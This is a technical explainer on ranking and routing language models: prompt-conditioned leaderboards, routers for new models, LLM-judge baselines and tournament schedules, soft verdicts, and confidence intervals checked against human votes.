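A general ranker needs a grade for every model's answer to every prompt. Grades give a complete order with ties, and they also show whether the best answer was any good. Arena's votes can't supply these grades, because an ordinary battle compares two models on a prompt that few other models answer. The IRanker routing data comes close, with ten scores for each of its 1,467 training queries. Those scores could have supported a full Plackett–Luce loss, with ties wherever two scores were too close to separate.

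The prompt should state the criterion plainly, for example that a cent of cost outweighs a small gain in accuracy. It should describe each candidate with useful information, such as its results on a few dozen sample prompts, rather than a line of praise. The training set should leave out some models entirely, since the ranker's main use is to rank models that didn't exist when it was trained. All ten models in the IRanker data date from 2024 or earlier.

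The test also has to be bigger. With ten candidates, a test needs about 660 cases to reduce the 95% margin of error around a chance-level score to 2 points. That is more than four times the 153 cases used to test IRanker and its rivals. The laboratory with ten versions could get 500 cases from the prompts it already has by grading all 5,000 answers.

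## Predicting which model will do best before it answers

A judge or a reward model scores finished answers, so using one to pick the best of ten models for a prompt means running all ten and discarding nine answers. A predictive ranker orders the models from the prompt alone, so only the chosen model has to run. IRanker did no better than chance at this when it had only a price and a one-line description of each candidate. Other rankers learn from records of the candidates' past performance, such as votes, graded answers or published benchmark scores.

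### One leaderboard per prompt

An ordinary Bradley–Terry leaderboard gives each model one strength for all prompts. In Prompt-to-Leaderboard (February 2025), Frick, Chen and colleagues let the strengths depend on the prompt. A language model reads the prompt x and, instead of writing text, outputs one strength for every model on the leaderboard. The prediction for a battle is then

P(A beats B, given x) = σ(θ_A(x) − θ_B(x))

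In this invented example, two prompts reverse the order of two models:

| Prompt | θ_A | θ_B | Gap | Predicted wins for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Write an SQL query that finds duplicate customers" | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 69% |
| "Write a toast for my sister's wedding" | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 35% |

The ranker learns from Chatbot Arena votes, each of which supplies a prompt, the names of two models and the winner. Training doesn't use the text of the answers. The loss is −log σ(θ_winner(x) − θ_loser(x)), as for a reward model. If a voter prefers B's answer over A's on the SQL prompt, the training step raises B's strength on that prompt and lowers A's, but doesn't directly change any other model's strength.

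A single prompt rarely gets enough votes for its own leaderboard, so the ranker has to generalize from similar prompts. Frick, Chen and colleagues found that this ability follows a power law like those that describe language models in general. This suggests that larger rankers and more votes will keep helping, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

To build a leaderboard for one user or topic, the software can run the ranker on a sample of the relevant prompts, average the predicted win rates for each pair of models, and fit one ordinary set of strengths to the averages. If 80% of a user's prompts resemble the SQL request and 20% resemble the toast, A should win 0.8 × 69% + 0.2 × 35% = 62% of battles, a lead of 87 points. For a user with the opposite mix, B leads by 55 points.

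Averaging the strengths themselves is simpler but can produce the wrong order. Suppose A's gap over B is 10 on one prompt in ten and −1 on the other nine. The average gap is 0.1 in A's favor, yet A would win only 34% of the battles, because A can win each battle only once, however large the gap.

### Routing by predicted strength

The simplest router sends each prompt to the model with the highest predicted strength on it. In January 2025, a router based on Prompt-to-Leaderboard took first place on Chatbot Arena, ahead of every individual model.

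Arena later trained a router called Max on more than 5 million votes. Arena's *Introducing Max* reports that it scored 1500 and ranked first overall and in coding, mathematics and expert prompts. A faster version scored 1495 and began its answers over 16 seconds sooner than the next-best model. On fixed benchmarks, Max only matched the top models. Its training votes came from the same site that ranked it, so part of its lead there may come from fitting those voters' tastes.

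The gain from routing can be small. On Arena's leaderboard for questions about images, its router, Max, beat the best single model by 3 points, which means winning 50.4% of battles. According to Arena's *Multimodal Max*, the router sent 62% of these prompts to one version of GPT-5.2, and sending the other 38% elsewhere gained 12 points. If that gain is relative to using GPT-5.2 for every prompt, Max would beat GPT-5.2 in about 54.5% of battles on that 38%. Max was also more than 20 seconds faster than the best single model, a difference many users would notice more than the 3 points.

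### A model with no record

Prompt-to-Leaderboard has one output for each model in its training data, so it has no output for a model released after training. Researchers who study recommender systems call this the cold-start problem. Those systems, for example, can't predict who will like a film that nobody has rated.

One remedy is to add an output for each new model and train only that part of the network. *Federate the Router* (2026) withheld three models from a router's initial training. Each participant then ran the new models on 10% of its prompts, and the software trained only the new outputs. The router made good use of the larger pool of models. But if the network's hidden state has 1,024 numbers, each new output has about 1,024 weights, too many to learn well from a few dozen results.

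In *EmbedLLM*, Zhuang, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave each model an embedding, a learned list of numbers that describes it. They recorded which of 36,054 benchmark questions each of 112 open models got right. A text encoder turns each question into a list of the same length. A network multiplies this list by the model's embedding, position by position, and converts the result into the probability that the model will answer correctly. Training gives models with similar strengths similar embeddings.

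On new questions, these predictions were right 74.1% of the time, compared with 71.5% for a method that looks up the most similar known questions. Increasing the training set from 5,000 questions to about 29,000 added less than one point, so the text of a question may contain limited information about which models will answer it correctly. As a router, the system beat the best single model over the whole test set. On each benchmark, it only came close to that benchmark's best model, so picking one model per benchmark would have worked about as well.

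Learned embeddings don't solve the cold-start problem either, because a new model has no embedding until someone retrains the system. *ICL-Router* (2025) tries to avoid this by building a profile of the new model from its results on a small set of queries.

Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference*, also calculate a model's description from test results. They run the new model on a small set of prompts with known answers. In one version, the software groups prompts by similarity and describes each model by its error rate in every group. It then sends a new prompt to the model with the lowest

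predicted error rate + λ × cost

where λ sets how much the user cares about price. The method routed effectively among more than 30 models that were absent from training. Its weakness is noise in small groups. With 400 test prompts in ten equal groups, a model that gets 70% right has a standard error of 7 percentage points in each group, larger than most gaps between good models.

### Learning from eight results

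Lai and Ye (2026) built RouteFM, which *Pretrain Once, Route Anywhere* calls a foundation model for routing, to work with such limited evidence. For each candidate, it receives a list of past prompts, each with a quality score and a relative cost, but never the candidate's name, maker or size. The network compresses each list into a profile and compares the new prompt with both the profile and the individual results. It then compares all the candidates with each other before predicting their quality and cost. Lai and Ye trained it on 1.73 million results and kept changing the task, the set of candidates and the number of results per candidate, so the network couldn't memorize which model was which and had to learn to predict from past results.

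They tested it on MMR-Bench, a benchmark with images that they had left out of training. The table gives the average quality of the chosen model's answers on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Router | 8 results per candidate | 64 results | 40% of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouteFM | 73.2 | 75.0 | 76.1 |
| EmbedLLM | 71.0 | 73.8 | 76.0 |
| ICL-Router | 70.5 | 73.3 | 74.5 |
| Context-Mean | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.8 |

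RouteFM's advantage is largest with eight results and nearly disappears when every router has plenty of data. When Lai and Ye added a new model to an existing pool, RouteFM overtook all the retrained routers once it had eight results from the new model. By 16 results, the larger pool also gave better answers than the original one.

Context-Mean appears, from its name, to pick the candidate with the best average so far, whatever the prompt. With 40% of the benchmark as evidence, it scores less than half a point below RouteFM. Two published routers, TRouter and InferenceDynamics, match Context-Mean's scores exactly in all nine of the paper's settings, so all three probably chose the same models. In these tests, much of a router's score comes from identifying the model that is best on average.

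### ModelLens

RouteFM still needs someone to run the new model and grade its answers. *Model Spider* (2023), an early learned ranker of pretrained models, reduces that work by ranking candidates from stored descriptions and running only the top few on the new task. With ten models and eight datasets, it averaged a weighted tau of 0.800. (Weighted tau is a version of Kendall's tau in which mistakes near the top count more.)

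*ModelLens* (Cai, Mo and colleagues, May 2026) ranks models for a whole new dataset, rather than for a single prompt, without running any of them on it. It receives each model's name, text description, size and architecture family, such as Llama or Qwen, along with a description of the dataset, the type of task and the measure of success. It also learns an embedding for each model and dataset in its training data.

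ModelLens is trained on 1.62 million published scores for about 47,000 models on 9,600 datasets. Most of the scores come from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, including tables that a language model extracted from the models' documentation, so developers presumably reported many of them themselves. Because scores on different measures aren't comparable, ModelLens learns mainly from the order of models within each test. It uses a pairwise loss and a Plackett–Luce loss over the full order, with a small additional loss for predicting standardized scores.

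A model's final score is the sum of two parts. One depends only on the model's size and family, and captures the tendency of larger models to do better. The other uses all the inputs and captures how well the model suits the dataset. Training replaces the learned embedding with a shared "unknown" embedding 10% of the time, which forces the network to use the name and description. The network can then score a new model without retraining by giving it the "unknown" embedding.

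Cai and colleagues compared ModelLens with ZAP, an earlier method that also predicts performance from features of the model and dataset:

| Test | ZAP, weighted tau | ModelLens, weighted tau | ModelLens ranks the best model first | Best model in its top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing scores for known datasets | 0.763 | 0.868 | 15.3% | 52.1% |
| 609 new datasets | 0.253 | 0.745 | 26.6% | 45.6% |
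| 375 new models | 0.307 | 0.402 | 0.9% | 13.7% |

(A separate breakdown of the 609 new datasets in the same paper gives 31.6% and 59.7% for the last two columns.)

ModelLens works far better on new datasets than on new models. For a new dataset, it can use the candidates' results on other datasets. For new models, it has only their descriptions, and it almost never ranks the best one first. The model it ranks first is often fairly good (nDCG@1 of 0.929), but ranking by number of downloads scores 0.861.

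A harder test removed 13 whole families from training, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek. Tau on models from those families fell to −0.075, slightly worse than a random order. Even a version trained on all the families reached only 0.157. Cai and colleagues emphasize that the best model was still in the predicted top ten 77.5% of the time, on tests with at least ten candidates. But tests averaged only about 18 results each, and a random shortlist of ten from 18 candidates would include the best one more than half the time.

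Cai and colleagues also used ModelLens to choose the candidate models for other routers. They started with six older models and replaced most of them with recommended models of similar or smaller size. Average accuracy on five question-answering datasets rose by between 22% and 81%, depending on the router. Much of this gain came from using newer models. On the Natural Questions dataset, one router's accuracy was 38.8% with the original six models and 52.4% with ModelLens's choices. Switching to the newest model of the same family and similar size, where one existed, gave 50.8%, or nearly 90% of the improvement, although ModelLens's set needs about a fifth less computation.

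### The Million LLMs track

In 2025, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared tests run by the US standards agency NIST, included a larger version of the task. Participants in its Million LLMs track had to rank more than 1,000 language models for each new question without running any of them. They received about 15,000 earlier queries, with every model's answers and the probabilities the models had assigned to their own words, and 342 practice questions with grades.

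The organizers simulated the pool of models with a single language model and over 1,100 collections of web pages (Kanoulas, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track*). Each "expert" could draw on only one collection. Participants were therefore predicting which collection held the answer, so we can learn little from the test about differences in reasoning or writing skill.

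NIST staff wrote 50 questions that three ordinary models had answered poorly. The organizers planned for people to grade the experts' answers but could not fully do this, so GPT-5 compared each answer with a reference answer and scored it 0, 1 or 2. Of the 37 questions with reference answers, only 16 received an at least partly useful answer from any expert, and the official results are based on those 16.

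Six groups submitted 19 rankings. The official measure was nDCG@10, which adds up the grades of the top ten models, with less weight for lower places, and divides the sum by the best possible sum. The highest score was 0.174 and the lowest 0.055. If a question has at least ten full experts, a list with one expert in second place and nine useless models scores 0.14, and moving that expert to first place gives 0.22. The best system therefore scored about as well as a list with one useful model near the top.

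With so few questions, the order of the leading systems means little. If a system's score typically varied by 0.2 from one question to another, its average would have a standard error of 0.05, about nine times the gap between first and second place. None of the top systems trained on the graded practice questions. The best system that did train on them ranked lower, with a score of 0.152, perhaps because 342 examples were too few and the test questions were of a different kind. One successful method instead compared the new question with each model's past answers.

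In *Discovering Expert LLMs via Next-Token Log Probabilities and Supervised Ranking*, Poerwawinata and Qiao trained their entry, a ranker, to treat a model's confidence in its answer as a sign of quality. Removing the question from the ranker's input barely changed its score, which fell from 0.364 to 0.359 on their own evaluation. Those scores are far above the official ones, so the two sets aren't comparable. The ranker had mostly learned a single order of models and returned nearly the same list for biology, law and history. A builder can check for this by giving the ranker a fixed or shuffled prompt. If its score hardly drops, an ordinary leaderboard would work as well with less computation.

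### Changes and failures that a predictor misses

A predictive ranker relies on past results, so its predictions can become outdated when a model changes. If a company updates a model without renaming it, Prompt-to-Leaderboard still gives the old version's strengths, and ModelLens still uses the old version's scores. Arena describes Max's candidates as a snapshot from the router's last training and evaluation, and updates the router periodically. RouteFM can use new results without retraining, but someone has to collect them. One precaution is to rerun a fixed set of graded prompts on every candidate each week. With 200 prompts, a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% would usually be distinguishable from chance variation.

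The ranker also can't detect when a usually good model has failed. In the SQL example, model A wins 69% of battles, so it loses 31% even if the prediction is exactly right. Those losses might include an invented column name or a query that stops halfway. The same model can write a correct query on one attempt and a broken one on the next, but the prediction stays the same because the prompt does. Catching the error requires reading or running the answer. A builder who can generate two or three answers per prompt could use the ranker to choose the models and a reward model to choose among their answers.

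For the laboratory with ten versions of one model, a ranker that relies on descriptions is almost useless. All ten have the same size and family, so the part of ModelLens's score that depends on those is identical. The scores can differ only because of the names and whatever the engineers write in the descriptions. RouteFM could use graded answers from each version, but once the laboratory has graded all ten on the same 500 prompts, it can rank them by their average grades. A predictor would then be useful only for routing, if some versions are better at particular kinds of prompt.

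## Turning verdicts into ratings of models

Bradley–Terry ratings fitted to a judge's verdicts also depend on which models the laboratory pairs and whether it counts a narrow win as a full one. The laboratory then has to estimate how much its ratings could differ from the ones human voters would have produced.

### One baseline or many opponents

The schedule that needs the fewest verdicts pairs every model with one fixed opponent, the baseline, and ranks the models by their win rates against it. Two widely used benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, work this way. If the laboratory used one of its ten versions as the baseline, it would need nine pairings instead of 45, and so 9,000 verdicts instead of 45,000.

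The drawback is that a different baseline can give a different order. Suppose A beats B in 55% of battles, A beats C in 70%, and B beats C in 75%. The table shows each model's win rate against the baseline, with the baseline itself at 50%:

| Baseline | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 45% | 30% | A, B, C |
| B | 55% | 50% | 25% | A, B, C |
| C | 70% | 75% | 50% | B, A, C |

With C as the baseline, B ranks first, although it loses to A head to head. If every pair plays 100 battles, A wins 125 in total, B 120 and C 55. When every pair plays equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks models by total wins, so it puts A narrowly first.

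Circular preferences make the problem worse. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for them in GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts on 20 models that had answered AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. The judge's preferences were circular on 2.9% of prompts for three models of similar strength, and on 0.25% for three models far apart in strength. If near-ties that break the order also count, the figures rise to 8.5% and 4.0%. By that broader count, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker judge, was inconsistent on 21% to 23% of prompts.

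Most of these cycles disappear when the verdicts on all prompts are added up. When the researchers averaged both answer orders, no three of the 20 models formed a cycle overall. When they used a single random order for each comparison, one cycle appeared, in which Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi beat Claude 3 Opus, and Opus beat Qwen. Each of the three would come first with one baseline and last with another.

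Even without overall cycles, the choice of baseline changed the ranking. Xu and colleagues ranked the models 20 times, using each model as the baseline once. Only 20% of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of the models had the same place in any two rankings.

Position bias causes many of the circular verdicts. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) dropped verdicts that changed with the order of the answers and found that at most 1.7% of three-way comparisons were circular. Random verdicts would make 25% of them circular. The rate also varies by judge. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports a rate of 4.7% for GPT-4o and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Asking the judge to reason first doesn't necessarily reduce circularity. It made GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts less dependent on position, but the number of prompts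 with circular preferences rose from 23 to 47.

A round-robin, in which every model plays every other, avoids having to choose a baseline. Xu and colleagues compared round-robin and fixed-baseline rankings with Chatbot Arena's human ranking, after correcting the verdicts for answer length. The fixed baseline put 17 of the 190 pairs of models in the wrong order, and the round-robin put 13. Correcting for length had a larger effect, since without it the fixed baseline got 35 pairs wrong. A builder with a limited budget should therefore deal with known biases before paying for a full round-robin.

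### The best baseline is an average model

If a baseline is unavoidable, the strongest available model is usually a bad choice, as Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) found in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*. They compared every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, using five judges, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. They then ranked the models using each of the 22 in turn as the baseline, and compared these rankings with the one based on all the pairings.

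With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, which ranked near the middle of the set. The ranking based on it had a Kendall's tau of 0.957 with the ranking from the full schedule, which means 5 of 231 pairs were in the wrong order. The worst baseline was o3, the strongest model in the set, with a tau of 0.818 and 21 wrong pairs. Llama 4 Maverick, which ranked near the bottom, was almost as bad, with 20 wrong pairs.

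If the baseline is too strong, many prompts reveal little about how the other models compare. With o3 as the baseline, it beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so the results there could not show which of the losers was better. If a share p of the other models beats the baseline on a prompt, the prompt separates about 2p(1 − p) of the pairs among them, which is half of the pairs when p is 50% but only 18% when p is 10%. The judges in this study also distinguished clear wins from slight ones, which separates more pairs, but o3 still separated only 45% of pairs on an average prompt. The best baseline on this measure, o3 Mini, separated 61%.

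These percentages determine how many prompts a benchmark needs. Suppose one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts that separate them. Detecting this difference 80% of the time takes 617 such prompts, which means about 1,010 prompts in total with o3 Mini as the baseline or 1,370 with o3. Arena-Hard has 750 prompts, too few to detect a difference this small that reliably with any of the 22 baselines.

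A builder can identify bad baselines with a small test. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used just ten prompts and eight models to estimate how well each candidate separated the others, and their estimates correlated above 0.91 with those from the full data. "Average" here means average among the models in the test. If the laboratory's ten versions are all strong, a mid-table model from a public leaderboard would lose to all of them on most prompts, so one of the ten would be a better baseline. With only three models, comparing all the pairs takes no more comparisons than testing each model against an outside baseline.

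A good baseline can't make up for a poor judge. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, even the ranking from the full schedule had a tau of only 0.495 with Arena's human ranking.

### Fewer comparisons with Swiss pairing

A Swiss tournament, a format borrowed from chess, pairs each model with several others but not all of them. The first round's pairings are random. In each later round, every model faces a new opponent with a similar record. The usual number of rounds for n models is log₂(n), rounded up, according to *DR-Arena* (2026), a test of research agents. Ten versions would play four rounds of five pairings each, so the laboratory would need 20,000 verdicts instead of 45,000. Most of the skipped pairings are between strong and weak models, where the winner is easy to predict.

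Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorRank*, tried different budgets on jokes written by nine models. A round-robin takes 36 comparisons per prompt. The researchers measured how well the rankings from two judges agreed at each budget:

| Comparisons per prompt | Share of round-robin | Tau between the two judges |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 100% | 0.889 |
| 12 | 33% | 0.861 |
| 8 | 22% | 0.806 |

The same models came first, eighth and ninth at every budget, and only the places in between changed. The table shows how far the judges agree with each other, which is only indirect evidence that rankings made on smaller budgets match the full one. *PsychePass* (2026), which ranks models on simulated therapy sessions, compared the two kinds of ranking directly and found that four Swiss rounds gave nearly the same ranking as a round-robin at about half the cost.

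Xu and colleagues adapted the idea for adding one model to an existing leaderboard. The new model plays a randomly chosen opponent on every prompt and gets a provisional rating. It then repeatedly plays the closest-rated model it hasn't yet met, and the software updates the ratings after each match. On a leaderboard of 20, the new model needs five opponents instead of 19. Rankings built this way and round-robin rankings matched Chatbot Arena almost equally well.

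The number of prompts can also differ from pair to pair. In *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026), a sorting algorithm decides which two models to compare next, and the comparison stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Each model has a running total that starts at 1. With an assumed win rate of 60%, a win multiplies the model's total by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. The comparison ends when either total reaches 20, which keeps the probability of naming the worse model at 5% or less.

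When the assumed win rate matches the true one, a pair that splits 90 to 10 takes about 8 verdicts, one that splits 60 to 40 takes about 150, and one that splits 51 to 49 would take around 15,000. A builder should therefore set a limit and call pairs that reach it tied. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also have a language model pick prompts that are likely to separate the two models, and they weight the results to correct for that selection. The whole method produced accurate rankings with 7% to 22% of the full budget.

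### Counting a narrow win as less than a full win

Kargi and Salinas attribute the exaggerated gaps between models' ratings to judges' hard verdicts. These record only which model won, so a score of 9 against 8 counts the same as 8 against 2. Their method, Soft-Elo, fits the ratings to win probabilities instead, much as Arena AutoEval does with its reward model's scores.

The judge rates each answer from 1 to 10 on six criteria, such as factuality and clarity. The software averages the differences between the two answers' scores, does the same with the answers in the opposite order, and averages the two results into one score difference, s. The result of the battle is then

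P(first answer wins) = σ(βs)

where β shows how much one point from this judge is worth in human votes. When β is close to zero, every battle counts as nearly a draw. When it is large, the method gives almost the same results as hard verdicts.

Kargi and Salinas find the β that best predicts human votes, leaving out ties. Larger score differences carry more information. The judge and the voter picked the same winner 53% of the time when the scores were almost equal, and 85% of the time when they differed by more than four points. For DeepSeek-V3.2, β is 0.36, so a one-point lead counts as a 59% chance of winning and a four-point lead as 81%.

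Suppose a model wins 90 of its 100 battles against an opponent and the judge is DeepSeek-V3.2:

| How the battles count | Average result | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Hard verdicts | 90% | 382 |
| Soft verdicts, every battle decided by one point | 57.1% | 50 |
| Soft verdicts, wins by four points and losses by one | 76.9% | 209 |

In the second row, the average is 0.9 × 58.9% + 0.1 × 41.1% = 57.1%, which corresponds to a lead of 50 points. The judge prefers the model consistently but only slightly, and human voters would often disagree with the judge over such small differences. Hard verdicts make the judge's consistency look like a large difference in quality.

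### Tests on 55 models

To test the method, Kargi and Salinas treated each of 55 models from Chatbot Arena as if it were new. They did this for eight judges, each of which had scored about 25,000 battles. For each model, they took the following steps:

1. Set aside all battles involving the model, and fit β to the human votes on the other 54.
2. Convert the judge's score differences in all battles into probabilities.
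3. Fit ratings for the other 54 models.
4. Keep those ratings fixed and find the rating that best explains the new model's battles.
5. Compare it with the rating the model gets from human votes.

The table gives the average error in Elo points:

| Judge | β | Hard verdicts | Soft verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.36 | 63.4 | 17.1 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.54 | 55.9 | 15.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.38 | 48.2 | 21.0 |
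| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.58 | 47.4 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.60 | 46.0 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.41 | 43.9 | 24.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.46 | 34.5 | 19.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.50 | 27.5 | 16.7 |
| Average | | 45.9 | 17.9 |

Errors fell for every judge, but the order of the models barely changed. Its Spearman correlation with the human ranking rose or fell by at most 0.012. In Xu and colleagues' data, too, soft verdicts corrected the order of only two more pairs out of 190. A laboratory that only wants to know which of its ten versions is best therefore gains little from soft verdicts. They are useful for placing a model on a human leaderboard or predicting how often users will prefer it.

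The size of each win seems to matter less than the method's design suggests. When Kargi and Salinas counted every win as a 75% chance of winning, whatever the score difference, the average error was 17.5 points, compared with 17.8 for Soft-Elo in the same test. But they chose 75% with hindsight. Using 55% gave an error of 40.9, and 95% gave 35.4. So most of the improvement comes from shrinking the gaps by the right amount, and the human votes are needed to find that amount. The votes don't have to cover many models, since fitting β on five models instead of 44 raised the error only from 17.8 to 19.2.

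Soft verdicts overcorrect slightly. With hard verdicts, the weakest quarter of the models were rated 61 points too low on average and the strongest quarter 40 points too high. With soft verdicts, the weakest quarter were rated 12 points too high and the strongest 24 points too low, so a laboratory with a leading model can expect its rating to be somewhat too low.

The average error can also fall while the ranking gets worse. Kargi and Salinas repeated the test on votes from ComparIA, the French government's comparison site, where the score differences from two Qwen judges poorly predicted how people voted. The fitted β fell to about 0.13, which moved all the models' ratings closer together. With Qwen 3 32B as the judge, the average error fell from 62 to 50 points, but the Spearman correlation dropped from 0.81 to 0.58. This judge also changed its preferred answer in 47% of comparisons when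 the order of the answers was swapped, a warning sign that a builder can check for without human votes.

### What the bootstrap leaves out

Most leaderboards estimate the uncertainty of a rating with the bootstrap. The software draws 25,000 battles at random from a pool of 25,000, returning each one after drawing it, so some battles appear several times and others not at all. It refits the ratings to this sample and repeats the process a few hundred times. A model's confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of its ratings.

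In HumorRank, 200 such rounds gave GPT-5 a rating of 1315, with an interval from 1301 to 1329. Intervals for ranks work the same way and are often wide. In *SWE-Duel* (2026), a tournament for coding agents, the top entry's interval ran from first to fifth, and no two adjacent entries were clearly different.

These intervals can be too narrow even as estimates of random error. In most of the simulations in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), bootstrap intervals for ranks contained the true rank less often than they should have. Verdicts on the same prompt also aren't independent. The laboratory's 45,000 verdicts come from only 500 prompts, so an unusual prompt affects 90 of them. The laboratory should therefore resample whole prompts, together with all their verdicts. *AmbiHTMLBench* (2026), a test of document parsing, does this with its 1,113 pages.

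The bootstrap can't detect systematic error, because a judge that overrates long answers does so in every resample. AmbiHTMLBench lists systematic bias among the errors its intervals leave out, and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) gives the same warning about changing the judge. Kargi and Salinas found an extreme case on the Arena-Hard leaderboard. One judge gave Gemini 2.5 a win rate of 79.0% ± 2 and another gave it 49.1% ± 2.5, which moved it from second place to eighth.

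*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) checked 15 expected results between pairs of models. Its main judge reproduced 12, but judges from a second model family overturned four of those. The standard was strict, requiring a result to hold for every judge in all ten runs, but resampling the main judge's battles would not have revealed this disagreement.

### Intervals based on past errors

To include systematic error, Kargi and Salinas look at how far the judge's ratings have been from human ratings in the past. Their method, conformal prediction, needs a group of older models that have both kinds of rating. They used 27 models for this and tested the intervals on the other 28:

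1. For each older model, take the gap between its two ratings and divide it by the bootstrap standard error of the judge's rating.
2. Sort the 27 results from smallest to largest and take the 26th, q.
3. Give the new model an interval that extends q standard errors to either side of its judge rating.

Suppose q is 4, and a new model has a judge rating of 1480 with a standard error of 9. The interval is then 1480 ± 36, or 1444 to 1516. An ordinary 95% interval would be 1480 ± 18.

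Step 2 works because, if the new model resembles the old ones, its result is equally likely to fall in any of the 28 places among theirs. The chance that it falls in one of the first 26 is 26/28, or 93%, which meets the target of 90%. This doesn't require errors to follow a bell curve or any other particular shape.

Depending on the judge, the typical interval was between 132 and 261 points wide with hard verdicts and between 74 and 143 with soft verdicts. The intervals from soft verdicts contained the human rating 92% to 96% of the time, so they were narrower without missing it more often. Even the narrowest are too wide to order the top ten models on Arena's text leaderboard, whose ratings span only 26 points.

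### When new models differ from old ones

The 90% guarantee depends on new models resembling the old ones, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. Kargi and Salinas tested the guarantee on a newer set of Arena votes, using 1, 8 and 22 May 2025 as cutoff dates. For each date, they fitted everything on models that had appeared by then and rated those that came later. With soft verdicts, the intervals contained the human rating 93% of the time on average, compared with 78% for hard verdicts. The soft-verdict intervals had to be wider than in the main test, at 129 points, and the average error was 25 points instead of 18. The three dates span only three weeks, so we can't tell from this test how long a calibration lasts.

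Moving to a different set of votes caused more trouble. Kargi and Salinas took β and q from the original Arena data and applied them to the newer Arena data and to ComparIA, leaving out the Qwen judges:

| New data | Coverage with the old q | Coverage with a new q |
|---|---|---|
| Newer Arena votes | 71.2% | 94.0% |
| ComparIA (French) | 82.4% | 94.6% |

The old β worked almost as well as a new one, raising the average error by less than one point. Coverage fell with the old q because the judges' errors were larger on the new data. Calculating a new q restored coverage, but this requires human ratings for some of the models in the new setting. A laboratory that calibrates on Arena's public votes and then rates models on its customers' coding sessions could therefore report 90% intervals that are right only 70% or 80% of the time.

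The guarantee is also an average over all models, so the intervals could cover 90% of models overall while missing many of the strongest, on which the judges disagreed most. The errors for the laboratory's ten versions are probably similar, since the judge will overrate or underrate their shared style in all of them. The differences between their ratings may therefore be more accurate than the separate intervals suggest, although Kargi and Salinas didn't test this. But if the laboratory tuned some of the versions to score well with the judge, those versions no longer resemble the models used for calibration, and neither their intervals nor the differences can be trusted.

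## Testing a ranker against human and benchmark orderings

A builder can test how far to trust a ranker by having it rank models whose order is already known from human votes or from questions with answer keys. The result depends heavily on which models are ranked and which judge ranks them. In the studies below, Kendall's tau between the judge's ranking and the reference ranges from below zero to above 0.9.

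### Setting up the test

The builder should keep the test models, as well as the test prompts, out of the training data. If one company's chatbot won most of the battles that a reward model learned from, the reward model may simply have learned to give that chatbot's style a high score. It would still rank the same models correctly on new prompts, but its scores would be useless for a model with an unfamiliar style. The builder should also keep out close relatives of the test models, because versions from one company write alike. ModelLens lost nearly all its skill when Cai and colleagues removed whole model families from its training data.

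It is safest to test a ranker on models released after its training data ends. Arena did this with AutoEval and found a correlation above 0.98 with live votes. A prompted judge needs the same precaution, since it may have read public battles and their votes during its own training. *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark designed to avoid this problem for judges of systems that search documents and write answers with citations. The judges are run on new entries to shared research tasks before the human assessors' labels come out, so no developer can have trained on the labels. The builder should also settle the judge's prompt and the analysis before looking at the human results. If someone tries twenty prompts on the test data and reports the best one, its score will be high partly by luck.

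The next step is to measure single verdicts, the order of the models and the distances between them separately. Kargi and Salinas measured all three for their eight judges. These four show how little the measures have to do with each other:

| Judge | Single verdicts (kappa) | Order (Spearman) | Average rating error, in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.231 | 0.967 | 46.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.230 | 0.976 | 55.9 |
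| Qwen 3 32B | 0.162 | 0.968 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.147 | 0.868 | 43.9 |

Of the eight judges, Qwen 3.5 27B agreed best with individual voters, and Gemma 4 26B produced the best ordering. Qwen 3 32B came closest to the human ratings, although its kappa was the second lowest.

A test also needs enough models. A random ranking gets a tau of 0.17 or more about 30% of the time with nine models, but only about 10% of the time with 30. The builder should report results for close pairs separately, since people don't need a ranker to compare a new model with one released three years ago. The laboratory with ten versions of one model has only close pairs. Its best test set is probably its own earlier versions, if its users have already voted on them.

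### Why weak verdicts can still give a good order

Suppose users prefer A to B in 60% of battles, and a judge agrees with the user only 60% of the time, with its mistakes falling at random. The judge picks A in 60% of the battles that A won and in 40% of those that B won:

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

Model A still ranks first. If the judge agrees with users in a share a of battles, it keeps a fraction 2a − 1 of the true margin. Here a is 0.6, so the judge keeps a fifth of the margin, and a 60% win rate is measured as 52%. For a 95% interval around the measured rate to exclude 50%, the smaller lead requires about 2,400 verdicts instead of 96, which is 25 times as many but still affordable.

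Suppose the judge is also biased toward B's style, and this lowers A's measured rate by five points, to 47%. The order flips, however many verdicts the builder collects. A judge that agreed with users 80% of the time would have measured 56% without the bias and 51% with it, so accuracy on single verdicts does help, because it takes more bias to flip the order.

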